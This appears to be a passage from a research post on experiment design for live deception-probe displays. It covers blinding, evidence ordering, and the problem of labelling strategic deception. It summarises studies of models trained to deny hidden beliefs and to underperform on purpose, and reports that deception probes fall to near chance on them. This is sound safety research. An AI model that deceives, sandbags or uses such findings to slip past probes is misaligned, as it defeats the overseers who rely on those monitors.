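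A probe reading may be useful evidence, unlike a confession, which has no bearing on whether two fingerprints match. But *Biased and Biasing* points out that relevant information can also bias people, so the order in which they see it matters. It recommends starting with the evidence itself and then adding other information, beginning with the most objective and least likely to bias. For a live view, that means showing the transcript before the deception score. If the display also includes material such as the passages where the probe fired, the evaluator should probably see those before a single overall number.

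Giving a first verdict could change how the display affects evaluators. They may defend a judgement they have already made, or notice problems they would otherwise have missed, as some participants who estimated apartment prices first seem to have done. The experimenter should therefore ask only half the evaluators for a first verdict, as in Solomon's four-group design.

The guesses in step 4 show whether the sham was convincing. *Study Protocol*, the plan for a trial of a treatment for slipped discs, uses the same check on its assessors and compares the share of correct guesses with 50%. A high share wouldn't necessarily mean the experiment had failed, because evaluators might recognise a real display from the fact that it helped them understand the transcript, as a good display should.

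### Judges who never see the display

To test how a live display of a model's internal readouts changes the questions evaluators ask, researchers need to have evaluators talk to the model while seeing real readouts, shuffled readouts or none. Other judges then read the conversations without knowing which of these the evaluator saw.

Suppose evaluators with the real display call more models deceptive. If the blinded judges also find more deception in those transcripts, the display probably changed the conversations, for instance by prompting better questions or by provoking the model. If the judges find no difference, the display affected the evaluators' verdicts without making the text more suspicious. It may have biased the evaluators, or its readings may have revealed something the text didn't. Telling these two explanations apart requires knowing which models were actually deceptive.

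Medical research gives some idea of how much blinding matters. *Blinded Outcome Assessment Was Infrequently Used and Poorly Reported in Open Trials* cites reviews in which unblinded assessment exaggerated treatment effects by 27% to 68%, depending on the outcome. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* found that a lack of blinding had a negligible influence when objective and subjective outcomes were pooled, but exaggerated effects by about 0.23 standard deviations for subjective outcomes measured on a scale. *The impact of blinding on trial results* rates much of the evidence as low certainty. Still, whether a model was being evasive is a subjective judgement, the kind of outcome for which blinding seems to matter most.

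To keep the judges blind, someone who doesn't know the evaluator's verdict has to remove remarks that reveal the display, such as "Your deception score just jumped." The experimenter should also report how the judges were kept blind. *Blinding outcome assessors in randomised controlled trials of psychological interventions* found 18 trials that relied on assessors' ratings. All 18 trial reports described the assessors as blind, but five didn't explain how they were kept blind.

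### When nobody knows the right answer

The evaluator protocol depends on correctly labelled transcripts. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers don't yet have the labels they need for strategic deception. They define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to give someone a false belief to achieve something, and describe three reasons why it is hard to tell whether a model is doing this or only making a false statement.

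- **Reflex:** A dog that whines at the door may be trying to make its owner believe it needs to go out, or it may just have learned that whining leads to the garden. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably more like the dog that has learned a habit.
- **Role play:** One test casts the model as a secret service agent who hides a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with descriptions of its posture and expression, as if it were writing fiction. When the researchers asked who would write prompts from this collection of tests, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.
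- **Changed belief:** When a prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different model, it was very hard to make Gemini say otherwise. Smith and colleagues think the prompt had changed what the model believed about itself, in which case it wasn't lying.

A displayed reading could create the same ambiguities. Showing a model "Deception: 80" may prompt it to play a deceptive character. Its replies and readings might then both change without any attempt to mislead the user.

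Researchers can avoid part of the problem by training a known behaviour into a model, as Sheshadri and colleagues did for AuditBench. They can then compare the trained model with the original, which lacks the implanted behaviour.

But implanting a behaviour in a model doesn't establish what the model believes. If training makes a model deny that it invents citations, the model may know the denial is false, believe it, or have learned to say it as a reflex. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, surveyed seven families of such models and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about.

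Cooney and colleagues then trained 13 models based on two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters. These models mention the hidden belief in their written reasoning but deny it in their answers. Some believe the user is a woman, and others believe the user is a man. To test the belief without asking about it, the researchers used tasks such as translating "I went to the bakery" into French, which requires a masculine or feminine verb form. On average, the models based on the older Qwen version acted on the implanted belief in 60% of these tasks, and those based on the newer version did so in 78%. A translation like this is an unobtrusive measure in Webb's sense, and it would make a good outcome for the model protocol because it doesn't depend on a probe.

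Existing lie detectors did badly on these models. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest answers it clears, so guessing gives 0.5. A standard deception probe had a median balanced accuracy of 0.85 on ordinary models prompted to lie, but only 0.52 on the 13 trained models. A second probe, which reads the activations as the model answers "did you lie?", fell from 0.81 to 0.65. An AI judge that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, but that score overstates its accuracy because the researchers had kept only examples in which the reasoning revealed the belief.

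Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of verification is circular. To prove that a model secretly believes something, a researcher must already be able to detect the belief, so the test set can contain only lies that somebody can catch. Similarly, Smith and colleagues note that when researchers train a model on invented documents to give it a new belief, they still have to check whether the belief took hold, using the same uncertain methods they would use on any other model.

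For now, an experiment on live views should ask evaluators what a model does, such as whether it underperforms on mathematics questions, rather than whether it is lying, because the experimenter can mark answers about behaviour right or wrong. The experiment will show whether the display helps people find implanted behaviour, but not whether it would help with deception that arises on its own in ordinary training.

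Effects on wellbeing assessments are even harder to test for. A researcher can train a model to say that it is unhappy, or steer its activations along a direction labelled "sad", but no one would know whether the resulting model was unhappy. An experiment could show that a wellbeing display makes evaluators more likely to call a model distressed, but it could not show whether they had become more accurate, because the correct answers are unknown.
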